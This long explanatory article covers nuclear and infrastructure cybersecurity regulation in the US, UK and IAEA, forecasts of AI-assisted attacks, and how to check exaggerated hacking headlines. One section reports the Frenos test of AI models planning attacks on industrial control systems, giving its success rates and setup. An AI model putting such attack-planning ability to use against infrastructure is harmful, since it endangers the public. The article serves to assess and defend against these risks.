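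In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear plants. It creates no new legal duties. The regulators ask developers to match their precautions to how bad the consequences would be if the AI failed and how much it does without a person. An assistant that searches manuals would rate low on both, while AI that adjusted a reactor's cooling would rate high. The regulators also want developers to use established safety engineering around the AI, so that a conventional system can contain its mistakes, and to keep checking its performance after installation, since a model trained before a plant's pumps were replaced may misjudge how the plant behaves afterward. They want developers to pay particular attention to the people who will work with the AI, because a supervisor who can't tell when it is wrong adds little protection.

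Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries followed in December 2025 with principles, also voluntary, for AI in all operational technology, from waterworks to factories. The agencies tell operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it does something simpler methods can't, decide who is accountable for it, and keep both human oversight and a way to run the process if the AI fails. They prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back into the controls, an arrangement that a one-way gateway enforces. They also say that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

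By that standard, NIVA and Equipment AI are acceptable if staff actually check their advice. A reactor that needed people for less than five per cent of its normal operation would be much harder to reconcile with either document, unless its fuel stayed safe when both the AI and the crew made mistakes.

American guidance is likely to change soon. In September 2026 NRC officials said an updated AI strategy was months away, and Carusone said the agency needed to understand what an applicant's AI does, what evidence supports it and "how it could fail". Working out how a system could fail is already hard for conventional software, and it will be harder for a language model because the model can give different answers to the same question.

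## How operators and regulators decide which threats are credible

The state defines the attacker that a nuclear plant's operator must be able to resist, called the design basis threat, because no operator can defend against every imaginable attack and no inspector could enforce a duty to do so. The operator lists the digital equipment whose loss could affect safety, security or emergency response, and protects each item according to how serious its loss would be. Inspectors then check the operator's work.

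"Credible" has a narrower meaning in this procedure than in news reports. A threat is credible once the state decides that operators must be ready for it, even if nobody expects it in the next ten years.

### The attacker on paper

The American design basis threat, which sets out the attacks a plant must withstand, has a public outline and a secret version with the details. For sabotage, the outline in regulation 10 CFR 73.1 describes a well-trained group that is willing to kill and to die, may have help from an insider and may bring a vehicle bomb. It also lists "a cyber attack" but gives no details. Operators receive the secret version in confidence, because publishing it would also show attackers what a plant might not withstand.

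The secrecy is reasonable, but it means that outsiders can't tell whether the hacker whom American plants prepare for has a modern AI model.

An older rule limits what operators must prepare for. In 1967, after an objector argued that the Turkey Point plant in Florida needed protection against an attack from Cuba, the Atomic Energy Commission decided that operators need not design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States. Defending against those is the government's job. This rule makes sense for missiles but is hard to apply to hackers, because staff who find an intruder on a network usually can't tell whether the intruder works for a foreign government. In practice, an operator probably has to build the same barriers against criminals and states.

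### One tank of water

The main American rule on nuclear cybersecurity is 10 CFR 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (eCFR). It requires operators to provide "high assurance" that they have adequately protected certain digital systems against cyberattacks, up to and including the design basis threat. The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, including communications with the outside, as well as supporting equipment that could harm any of these functions if someone compromised it.

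In 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that the rule also applies to equipment on the electricity-generating side of the plant if its failure could cause an unplanned shutdown. So the pump controllers that froze at Browns Ferry would probably be on the list today, even though they were not part of a safety system.

The rule sets the goal but doesn't prescribe a method. Regulatory Guide 5.71, first published as NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), describes one method the agency's staff accept. Most plants started from an industry template, NEI's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010). Each document contains well over a hundred security measures, from password rules to staff training.

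Suppose a pressurised water reactor has a small device that measures the water level in the auxiliary feedwater tank and shows it in the control room. The device is digital, and operators rely on it when they cool the reactor after a shutdown, so it goes on the list of what the industry calls critical digital assets.

The next step is to work out what tampering with it would do. The tank holds 500 tonnes of water. By the decay-heat formula, a 3,000 MW reactor that has run for a year would boil away that much in about 14 hours after a shutdown, if the water started at its boiling point. If false readings made a tank that was only a third full look full, the operators would think they had 14 hours when they had a little over three.

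Industry guidance that the NRC accepts reserves the full set of measures for items whose compromise would directly harm an important function. An item can have a shorter set if staff would notice and correct the problem before it did any harm. Our tank also has a mechanical float gauge, which a worker reads once per 12-hour shift. If the level fell soon after one reading and the reactor then shut down, the tank could run dry before the next reading. So the device needs the full set unless the plant starts sending someone to read the gauge after every shutdown, in which case the shorter set may be enough.

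With the full set of security controls, the device would sit on the innermost network level, behind the one-way gateway, in a locked cabinet with its unused ports blocked. Technicians would follow the usual precautions with laptops and updates, and keep a clean copy of the device's program so they could restore it. If the manufacturer offered a version with a wireless connection, the operator would have to evaluate the change before making it.

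The operator keeps the detailed analysis at the plant, where NRC inspectors can ask for it. Inspectors come about every two years, sample items, read the reasoning behind each one and look at the equipment. For the tank device, an inspector might compare the display with the float gauge and check the log to see whether someone reads the gauge every shift.

The NRC tests a plant's guards with mock assaults, which the plant can fail, but it doesn't regularly stage mock cyberattacks. In 2019 the agency's inspector general found that its cyber inspections generally gave reasonable assurance but were not yet fully performance-based, meaning they were better at showing that a plant had its security measures than how well those measures worked.

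Operators must also report attacks to the NRC. A rule from 2015 sets the deadlines:

| What the operator has found | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An attack that harmed safety, security or emergency functions | Report within 1 hour |
| An attack that could have harmed them, or a suspected attack by someone with access to the systems | Report within 4 hours |
| Signs that someone is gathering information for an attack | Report within 8 hours |
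| A weakness in the plant's own cybersecurity | Record at the plant within 24 hours |

If staff found that someone had tampered with the tank device before the plant needed it, they would have four hours to report it. If they found only that a worker had been skipping the gauge, they would record it at the plant, and the public would probably never hear of it.

### What the 2026 rules change

The rule changes of 2026 alter very little for reactors already running in the United States. As of July 2026, the NRC had not amended 10 CFR 73.54 since 2015. In June 2014, the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the agency to narrow the rule so that it required protection mainly for digital equipment that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The agency refused seven years later and explained why in the Federal Register (NRC, 2021). The narrower rule would probably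 still have covered the tank device but not the telephone system for warning the authorities.

The NRC has created an alternative licensing route for new reactors, called Part 53, that suits any reactor design. A company that uses it may choose a different cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110 (eCFR, *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*). The NRC's March 2026 guide, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, describes one way to comply.

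The new rule requires "reasonable" instead of "high" assurance. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the commissioners had already said in 2016 that they treat the two as equivalent when they decide how much regulation a plant needs. The change in what the operator has to prevent is more important. The new rule covers cyberattacks that could disable the digital parts of the plant's physical security, or that could lead to a radiation dose outside the site above a set limit. That limit is 25 rem (250 millisieverts) for someone who spends two hours at the edge of the site, about 80 times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year.

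If the imaginary tank belonged to an advanced reactor with enough water above its core to cool it for a week without pumps, a false reading might never lead to such a dose. The operator could then leave the device off the list and spend the money elsewhere. That is sensible as long as the analysis is right, and the rule includes some safeguards against errors. The operator must include the analysis in its cybersecurity plan, whereas operators under the older rule can keep theirs at the plant. People who don't run the cybersecurity programme must also review it regularly.

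An attack that wrecked the turbine or kept the reactor shut for a month would not count under the new rule if it released no radiation and left the plant's security working. The owner would still have a strong financial reason to prevent it, but a region that depended on a few such reactors for its electricity might want more protection than the owner's self-interest provides.

### Britain and the IAEA

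British operators also plan against an attacker described in a classified government document. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack*, an entry in an earlier edition of the national risk register, says that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires nuclear power sites to demonstrate that they can defeat "very advanced attacks". ONR sets out the results it wants in its 2017 principles, and the operator writes a security plan for achieving them. ONR then approves the plan and inspects the site against it.

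An American inspector could check the tank device against the measures in the plant's plan. A British inspector would be more likely to ask how the operator knows that a false water-level reading can't mislead the control room. The operator might answer with a second gauge, a better device or a change in procedure. The British approach makes it easier to adopt new defences, because nobody has to rewrite a rule first. It is also harder for inspectors, who have to judge whether an argument is good enough, and operators can dispute their judgment for a long time.

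ONR also worked with Dragos on a paper about new threats to nuclear sites from 2026 to 2028 and beyond. The paper warns that operators will find it harder to rely on an air gap as they replace old equipment, and that attackers will use new technology mainly to improve existing methods and make it easier to disrupt industrial systems. It rates each threat by how much it could disrupt operations, which helps operators decide what to fix first.

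The IAEA publishes guidance that governments can turn into national rules, but it cannot fine operators or order them to change anything. Its central idea is a graded approach, in which a country or operator first ranks a plant's functions by their importance to safety and security, then gives each computer system a security level that matches the function it serves. The agency's example has five levels, with Level 1 the strictest. American plants number theirs in the opposite direction, so "Level 4" means the best-protected computers in an American document and something close to an ordinary office system in an IAEA one.

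According to NS Energy, Dias and colleagues praised the agency's work on common standards but found that governments often struggle to make private operators meet them, with delays and large differences between companies. A country's rules can therefore closely match the international guidance while one of its plants is years behind in meeting them.

### How governments grade likelihood and impact

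Governments also have to compare an attack on a nuclear plant with floods, pandemics and other risks. The UK government publishes its comparison in the *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment, which came out on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool and not a prediction.

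Each of its 95 entries gets a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands:

| Score | Chance of happening |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

Assessors estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over the next five years, but the chance of an attack over only the next two, because threats from people change faster. They score impact from minor to catastrophic, based on the worst of seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and loss of essential services.

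The scores apply to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that the assessors find plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The assessors can therefore leave a cyberattack that melts a reactor core out of the register if they think it too unlikely to plan around, even if no one has shown that it is impossible.

Pashby (2026), in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, reports that the 2025 edition of the register had a separate entry for a cyberattack on a nuclear site, which the government merged into a broader entry, "malicious attack: civil nuclear", in the 2026 edition. EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, pointed out that the cyberattack scenario is not a safety emergency. In that scenario, normal operations stop while investigators check that the critical systems are unaffected, and "the disruption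 is not a direct result of the attack". EDF has an obvious interest in stressing this, but it was quoting the register.

Earlier editions were similar. The nuclear scenario in the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* was a precautionary controlled shutdown and a temporary loss of electricity supply. The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks* noted that no radioactive contamination was expected in the 2023 register's cyber scenario, unlike in its conventional attack scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident* separately covered a release of radiation beyond the site and called it "extremely unlikely".

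Pashby gives no scores for the merged entry, and the register's main chart did not plot the old cyber entry separately, showing instead an average for several kinds of cyberattack on infrastructure. The nearest comparison is the new entry for a cyberattack on a water company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, which could mean up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. These figures don't carry over to nuclear sites, where the defences and the scenario are different.

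Even the figures for water are easy to misread. The official label for a 5 to 25 per cent chance is "highly unlikely", but that chance covers only two years. If it stayed the same in each two-year period, the chance over ten years would be between 23 and 76 per cent.

The merged nuclear entry also warns that AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and "lower the barrier for entry". The government's guide uses the same wording about cyberattacks in general, so the warning does not come from a separate finding about nuclear plants.

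### The forecast for 2028

On 3 November 2026, Britain's NCSC said in its annual review that it is "highly likely" that by 2028 AI-powered malware "will have been used in a ransomware attack" on critical national infrastructure (quoted in Milmo, 2026, *AI-powered malware 'highly likely' to be used to hack UK infrastructure*).

British intelligence analysts attach fixed probability ranges to phrases such as "highly likely" so that readers don't have to guess what they mean. "Likely" means 55 to 75 per cent, "highly likely" means about 80 to 90 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 per cent or more. The NCSC's "highly likely" therefore leaves a chance of about 10 to 20 per cent that its judgement is wrong.

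The forecast is made with confidence, but it covers a broad range of events. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. The British definition of critical infrastructure includes food, finance and health as well as energy, so an attack on one hospital's records would make the forecast correct, even with no physical damage and no power station involved.

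Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals carry out 20 ransomware attacks on British infrastructure by 2028, and each has a 10 per cent chance of involving AI-powered malware. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. That is within the "highly likely" range, but any particular organisation could still consider such an attack on itself improbable.

Ransomware can interrupt a physical service without reaching the controls. In May 2021 it infected office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American east coast, and the company itself shut the pipeline for several days. A nuclear operator might also shut down its plant while it checked its systems, much as in the risk register's scenario. However, the forecast is about criminals who want money and does not estimate the chance that someone will sabotage a reactor.

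According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026), the NCSC had also said in June that it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology in British infrastructure. Industrial equipment such as pumps and refrigeration often depends on such technology. But because the flaws are known, owners can fix them or take the equipment off the internet.

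The November review forecasts that attackers will use AI more to expand existing methods than to find entirely new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The week before, though, companies had been rushing to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped discover in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites.

### The complaint about checklists

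Some critics think this paperwork leaves operators compliant but poorly defended. Charlie Nickerson of Idaho National Laboratory told Lusk that regulations are essential but "were designed for a different era". The dates support him, since American operators had to submit their first cybersecurity plans by November 2009 and the NRC took 13 years to issue a second edition of its 2010 guide.

British critics have complained about the pace too. The government published a cybersecurity strategy for the nuclear industry in 2022 and gave itself until 2026–27 to carry it out. Chatham House's *The UK nuclear industry needs to take cybersecurity more seriously* (2023) called this too generous, because people had known about several of the risks for years. The institute's *The UK needs to move faster on nuclear energy cybersecurity* (2024) added that many of the recommendations had long been ordinary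 good practice. Michael Shanks, an energy minister, wrote in *Nuclear Power Stations* (2026), an April reply to a parliamentary question about attacks on nuclear plants, that the government regularly reviews its safety regime so that it responds to new threats.

The Sellafield prosecution shows how slow enforcement can be. The failings lasted about four years, and NS Energy reports that inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had repeatedly raised concerns about the site's cybersecurity. The operator had failed to protect sensitive nuclear information properly and had missed yearly security tests that its own approved plan required, including tests of its operational technology. In October 2024 a court fined it £332,500 plus costs, a small sum for a company that spends more than £2 billion a year. ONR said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

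This case is better evidence of weak enforcement than of bad checklists. The yearly tests were on a checklist, and an inspector who insisted on every item could have caught the failure in the first year. Dias and colleagues blame the way countries license nuclear sites, which they say often lets risky practices continue for a long time. A regulator can close a restaurant by taking away its licence, but closing Sellafield would leave the waste there, and the site would still need computers and staff to look after it.

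Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in his June speech that the language of risk "can do us a disservice" because it encourages managers to reduce a danger to a tolerable level and then stop. He prefers to call cybersecurity a contest in which the other side keeps improving. The idea of a contest fits an office network or an exposed waterworks controller quite well.

The usual reply is that an operator who starts from consequences doesn't need to guess what attackers will be able to do. If a false water level could harm the reactor, the plant needs a gauge that no computer can falsify, whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign army or an AI agent. Engineers call this approach cyber-informed engineering. Idaho National Laboratory, where Nickerson works, has a programme for it. In *Testimony of Virginia Wright* (2026), the programme's manager told a House subcommittee about the weaknesses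 of American water systems.

The reply is strong for equipment like the float gauge, which will work as well against the AI models of 2036 as against today's. But it depends on the operator thinking of every important consequence. At Hatch, a software update on an office computer shut down the reactor, and an analysis that missed the link between the two would have given that computer too little protection.

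An operator also can't judge from the consequences of an attack how strong a software barrier has to be. The consequences show that the tank device matters, but whether a particular password system will keep intruders away from it depends on who they are and what tools they have. This uncertainty matters most for a small reactor that accepts remote commands, because somebody still has to guess how capable the attacker will be and revise that guess often. AISI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only months, so a design basis threat that the government reconsiders every few years could be several generations of AI out of date.

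## How a finding becomes an exaggerated headline, and how to check one

News reports were exaggerating attacks on infrastructure long before AI agents existed. Three well-known reported hacks in the United States, in 2011, 2016 and 2021, turned out to be much smaller than first claimed, or not to be hacks at all. In all three cases, reporters were repeating something an official had written or said.

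### Three hacks that shrank

In November 2011 a water pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois. In a memo, the state's terrorism and intelligence centre blamed an intruder with an internet address in Russia, who had supposedly switched the control system on and off until the pump failed. Joe Weiss, the consultant who had warned that someone could deliberately cause a shutdown like Hatch's, obtained the memo and publicised it on 17 November.

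The next day, Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the attack "may have destroyed a pump", and that an official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was playing the incident down. Other outlets were less careful. Popular Science's headline, *Russian Hackers Breach Springfield, Illinois (?) Water Utility and Destroy Pump*, presented the hack and the pump's destruction as fact, since the question mark applies only to the town. Zetter (2011) reports in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* that dozens of sensational stories followed, some of which called the attack America's own Stuxnet.

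ICS-CERT, then the federal response team for industrial control systems, had learned of the memo on 16 November. It first examined a log file and found nothing to support the claim of an intrusion. TheBlaze's *This Smells to High Holy Heaven* (2011) reported that DHS announced on 22 November that it and the FBI had found no evidence of one. Weiss was frustrated because the memo had presented the attack as fact.

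Jim Mimlitz, a contractor from the St. Louis area, made the login from Russia while on holiday there with his family in June, after someone from the water district phoned and asked him to check some data. When the pump failed five months later, investigators found the Russian address and assumed that a hacker had stolen his password. The Associated Press (2011) reported that none of them phoned Mimlitz to ask.

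The official denial took five days, and the public learned about the holiday on 30 November, 13 days after the story broke. RFE/RL reports that DHS's intelligence office kept spreading the claim even after the FBI had found it baseless. A Senate report exposed this in October 2012. According to the ACLU's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*, the department defended its work as a success because it had generated "interest". MuckRock's *The other Russian cyberattack that never happened*, which mocked the story, wrongly put the pump in Indiana.

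On 30 December 2016 The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The day before, federal agencies had published technical signs of Russian hacking and asked companies to look for them. The utility, Burlington Electric, found a match on one laptop. It announced the same evening that the laptop was not connected to its grid systems, and the Post soon corrected its article. On 2 January the Post reported that Russian government hackers didn't appear to have targeted the utility. An employee had apparently set off the alert by checking a Yahoo email account, because one of the suspicious internet addresses also carried ordinary traffic.

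The third correction took more than two years. On 8 February 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had got into the water treatment plant in Oldsmar and raised the setting for lye to more than 100 times its normal level. Lye is a caustic chemical used in small amounts to make water less acidic. An operator saw the pointer moving on his screen and put the setting back at once. The sheriff said the public had never been in danger, because the water would have taken at least a day to reach anyone and would have passed other checks first. Many headlines nevertheless described an attempt to poison a town.

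In spring 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager said an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion was responsible. Neither statement rules out an attack, and the plant's remote access was poorly protected.

The corrections took such different lengths of time mainly because some facts were easier to establish than others. Burlington's staff knew what their laptop was connected to. In Illinois, a phone call would have been enough to establish the facts. At Oldsmar, it was hard to prove that nobody had broken in, and investigators rarely announce that they couldn't confirm something.

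### What the 90 per cent in the Frenos study measures

Findings about AI are often test results, which become exaggerated when the test conditions are left out. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. According to Yeni Şafak, the study's 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The percentages in the headlines refer to the complete attack plans.

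The fullest press account is Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. The researchers tested six frontier models (the most capable available) and four open-weight models (freely downloadable). They told each model about the target, the access it already had, the actions it could take and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a workable sequence, and the researchers used a simulation to check whether the plan would have reached the goal.

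| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The high and low figures for frontier models therefore measure the same thing in different models. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), published by Axios, makes this easy to miss. It gives the 90 per cent figure for three of the ten models, then gives only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent for "three models the researchers considered to be at the frontier". A hurried reader could conclude that the most advanced models did worse than the others, which is what Infobae reported. Yeniçağ, a Turkish newspaper, called the low figures "full success rates", as if the 90 per cent had counted partial successes.

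Yeni Şafak's article says clearly that only three models had the high rates, but its headline attributes the 90 per cent to "AI models" in general. If all ten models made the same number of attempts, their average would be between 38 and 43 per cent, depending on the results of the two open-weight models missing from the table. The average isn't a good measure of the danger either, since an attacker would choose the best model they could get.

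Frenos also distinguished between coverage, the share of attack routes for which a model produced a working plan at least once, and consistency, the share of all its attempts that worked. Suppose a model tries each of ten routes ten times and succeeds once on each. Its coverage is 100 per cent and its consistency is 10 per cent. A headline writer could truthfully use either number, and most readers wouldn't know about the other.

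Sabin also wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before freely available models made such attacks easier to carry out. Infobae attributed this prediction to the research, but it wasn't one of Frenos's results. According to Key4biz, the study doesn't establish when open-weight models will match the best ones, or show that this is inevitable or imminent. The prediction may well be right, and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models lag four to six months behind the best ones supports it.

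The models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they didn't have. In a real network, a plan that assumes access to a protected controller fails at that step, which at a nuclear plant is where the one-way gateway stands. But Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Axios that his team had used a relatively simple set-up and that better tools could have helped the models do better. The study is good evidence that some models can work out a sensible order of attack from information someone else has collected. That would help an intruder who was already inside a waterworks and didn't know what to do next.

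### GovAI's hundred-billion-dollar blackout

GovAI, a research organisation that studies the risks and regulation of AI, started with $100 billion of damage to the American economy and worked backwards to the kind of attack that would cause it. Its paper *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that the attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week.

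GovAI puts this at four orders of magnitude (about 10,000 times) more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid so far. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A hundred million people without power for seven days is 700 million person-days. The attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most some 56,000 customer-days, which is about 12,000 times less. (A customer can be a household of several people, so the true ratio is probably somewhat lower.)

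The researchers considered two ways of causing such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage important equipment, or start a blackout that spread through the grid and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make either attack possible. The main difficulty is organisational, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or even hundreds of targets.

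GovAI concluded that the scenario is a poor trigger for expensive precautions against this one danger. An AI system that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably create worse risks elsewhere. The strongest states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war. Attacks causing $10 billion in losses looked considerably easier, and GovAI thought they might be a more useful threshold.

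Michael Snyder retold this in a newsletter, where he called a long AI-caused power cut "not a theoretical threat". He wrote that, according to GovAI, one AI cyberattack could black out 100 million people and do $100 billion of economic damage. GovAI's analysis started by assuming $100 billion of damage, then estimated that reaching it would take a blackout affecting 100 million people. Snyder presented these numbers as a prediction and mentioned the hundreds of targets and the week-long duration only further down. GovAI's summary analyses the scenario without forecasting that it will happen.

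Snyder did keep one important caveat, that a single attack would not black out the whole country. Many of the incidents he lists are also real, including a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid that officials said they had stopped before it caused a blackout. A reader who dismissed the whole newsletter because of its alarming tone would miss this accurate reporting.

Snyder makes a similar leap in *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5*, which describes a draft federal plan for responding to the worst category of cyberattack and concludes that officials apparently think such an attack "quite likely". Governments also plan for events they consider very unlikely, including most of the scenarios in a national risk register.

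### Six checks

These cases suggest six questions to ask about any similar headline:

1. Did it happen at a real plant? The Verge opened its article on hacking nuclear systems with nuclear plant employees standing in a flooded room. They were taking part in an exercise, and the hacker had attacked a simulated coal plant.
2. Which system did the attacker reach? At Burlington it was a laptop with no connection to the grid controls.
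3. What access did the attacker start with? Frenos gave its models a starting point inside the network and a list of possible actions.
4. What happened physically, and for how long? The Illinois pump really did break, so this question has to include whether the attack caused the damage.
5. What did AI contribute? Snyder opens with a "relentless wave of AI cyberattacks" and gives the European refrigeration attacks as his first example, although Tom's Guide had found no confirmed evidence of AI in the earlier French one.
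6. Who gains if people believe the claim?

The fifth question is the hardest to answer because it requires knowing what the attacker could have done without AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which half of the participants at each skill level had AI tools and the others did the same hacking tasks without them. For complete attacks, the differences in success were generally too small to distinguish from chance. But the study used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were much weaker than the ones that later got through the hardened British range. A study can also miss a real effect if it has few participants. The experiment is therefore a good reason to ask for a comparison group, but weak evidence about how much today's models help attackers.

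Frenos (2026) may gain from its study's findings, because it advertises a product in which an AI agent looks for attack routes through a digital copy of a customer's network, and the study tested much the same skill. IT Brief UK reports the company's claim that its recurring revenue has grown more than tenfold since the start of 2025. This doesn't make the percentages wrong, and people who build such tools know how to test them, but it is a reason to want another group to repeat the test with named models. Public bodies have interests too, as does a nuclear operator that announces there is nothing to worry about. The department behind the false report praised it for generating "interest".

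### An invented headline

Suppose a website publishes the headline "AI Shuts Off Nuclear Reactor's Cooling in 40 Minutes". According to the article, a security company built a simulated nuclear plant and gave an AI model an account on the plant's control network. In four of ten runs, the model stopped the pumps that send water to the condenser. The fastest took 40 minutes.

The plant was simulated, so no reactor lost cooling. The pumps served the condenser, and a real plant that lost them would have to stop making electricity but could still cool its fuel. The model started inside the barrier that an outsider would have to cross. It took 40 minutes to stop the pumps, but overheating the fuel would also require the backups and the operators to fail, and the test ended before either could respond.

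If nobody told the AI model which pumps to stop, it inferred something about the plant on its own, but we can't tell how much it added without a human team doing the same task. The company sells monitoring software and benefits from the alarm, so its choice of the fastest run for the press release deserves some suspicion.

A more accurate headline would be "AI With a Login Stops Condenser Pumps in Four of Ten Simulated Runs", though few editors would print it. A plant's engineers should still read the study, because an attack like this could halt production for days and would put demands on the safety systems. The example is also realistic, since a journalist who knew only the name and score of the British "Cooling Tower" range could write nearly the same exaggerated headline without inventing anything.

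The same headline would be alarming if the answers were different. For example, a simulated attack would still be worrying if the model had started outside the plant and disabled the emergency cooling at an accurate copy of it, and trained operators had then failed to restore any cooling for hours.

If a headline claims that a real reactor in the United States has lost its cooling, readers can also check the NRC's public records. Operators must report an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor to the agency within hours, and it publishes these notices along with each reactor's daily power level. The NRC may withhold details of an attack, but a large power station's shutdown is hard to hide. If the article doesn't answer one of the six questions, the answer is unknown, and assuming either the worst case or the most comforting one would be a guess.

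### The cost of each mistake

Someone who remembers only the Illinois pump might wrongly dismiss the next report of a hacked waterworks. While that story was being discredited, a hacker got into the controls of a water system in Texas. According to Marketplace (2011), that break-in was real and was meant as a warning to improve security.

Experts have dismissed real dangers too. In a 2007 experiment called Aurora, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large generator using only computer code. Marty Edwards, who helped design the experiment, told The Verge that before the test, many people had "simply denied" that a cyberattack could cause physical damage. About two years later, Stuxnet was destroying centrifuges.

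The July 2026 attacks on water utilities were real, but they resembled the 2011 false alarm in Illinois. Both cases had a broken pump, a suspected hacker and a hostile country to blame. In 2026, a water authority said that "unauthorized cyber activity" may have caused a pump station to fail, and it told customers to boil their water, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. In Rapid City, South Dakota, employees noticed their wastewater computers behaving oddly and disconnected them from the internet. They were right to do that before anyone knew who was responsible, because utilities in several other states were having similar trouble the same week.

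People can also take too much reassurance from past numbers. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, another security vendor, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025. A shop owner relying on that figure would have had little warning of what happened the following October.

How much evidence a person should want before acting depends on what each mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent and p the chance that the warning is true. The precaution is worth taking if

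p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a town is warned of an attack on its pumps. Running them by hand for a day would cost $2,000 in overtime, and an attack would cause $400,000 of damage (both figures are invented). The overtime is 1/200 of the damage, so the town should switch to manual control if there is more than a 1 in 200 chance that the warning is true. A sensible manager would therefore act on many warnings that turn out to be false.

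The calculation changes when the precaution is expensive. Weiss's old estimate put the cost of shutting down a large nuclear plant at about $1 million a day, and a shutdown also removes a lot of electricity from the grid. But an operator who hears of a suspected intrusion can start with cheaper steps, such as comparing the control-room displays with instruments on separate circuits, disconnecting a laptop or phoning a contractor.

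A false alarm about a reactor could itself endanger the public. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to the strain of evacuation and the years of displacement that followed. A false report that persuaded a city to flee could do some of the same harm without any release of radiation. Repeated false alarms would also make people slower to leave when they had to.

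False reassurance causes harm later, when someone hasn't installed a fix or practised running the pumps by hand. People also tend to scrutinise it less, because "plant is safe" is a duller story than "plant is hacked". In March 2026 Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, said that the threat to the grid was "certainly escalating and intensifying". McDonnell (2026) also noted in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach. Both statements can be true, and a reader who saw only one would be misled.

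The six checks also work on denials. When the Kudankulam plant first denied a break-in, asking which system it meant would have shown that the denial covered only its control systems.
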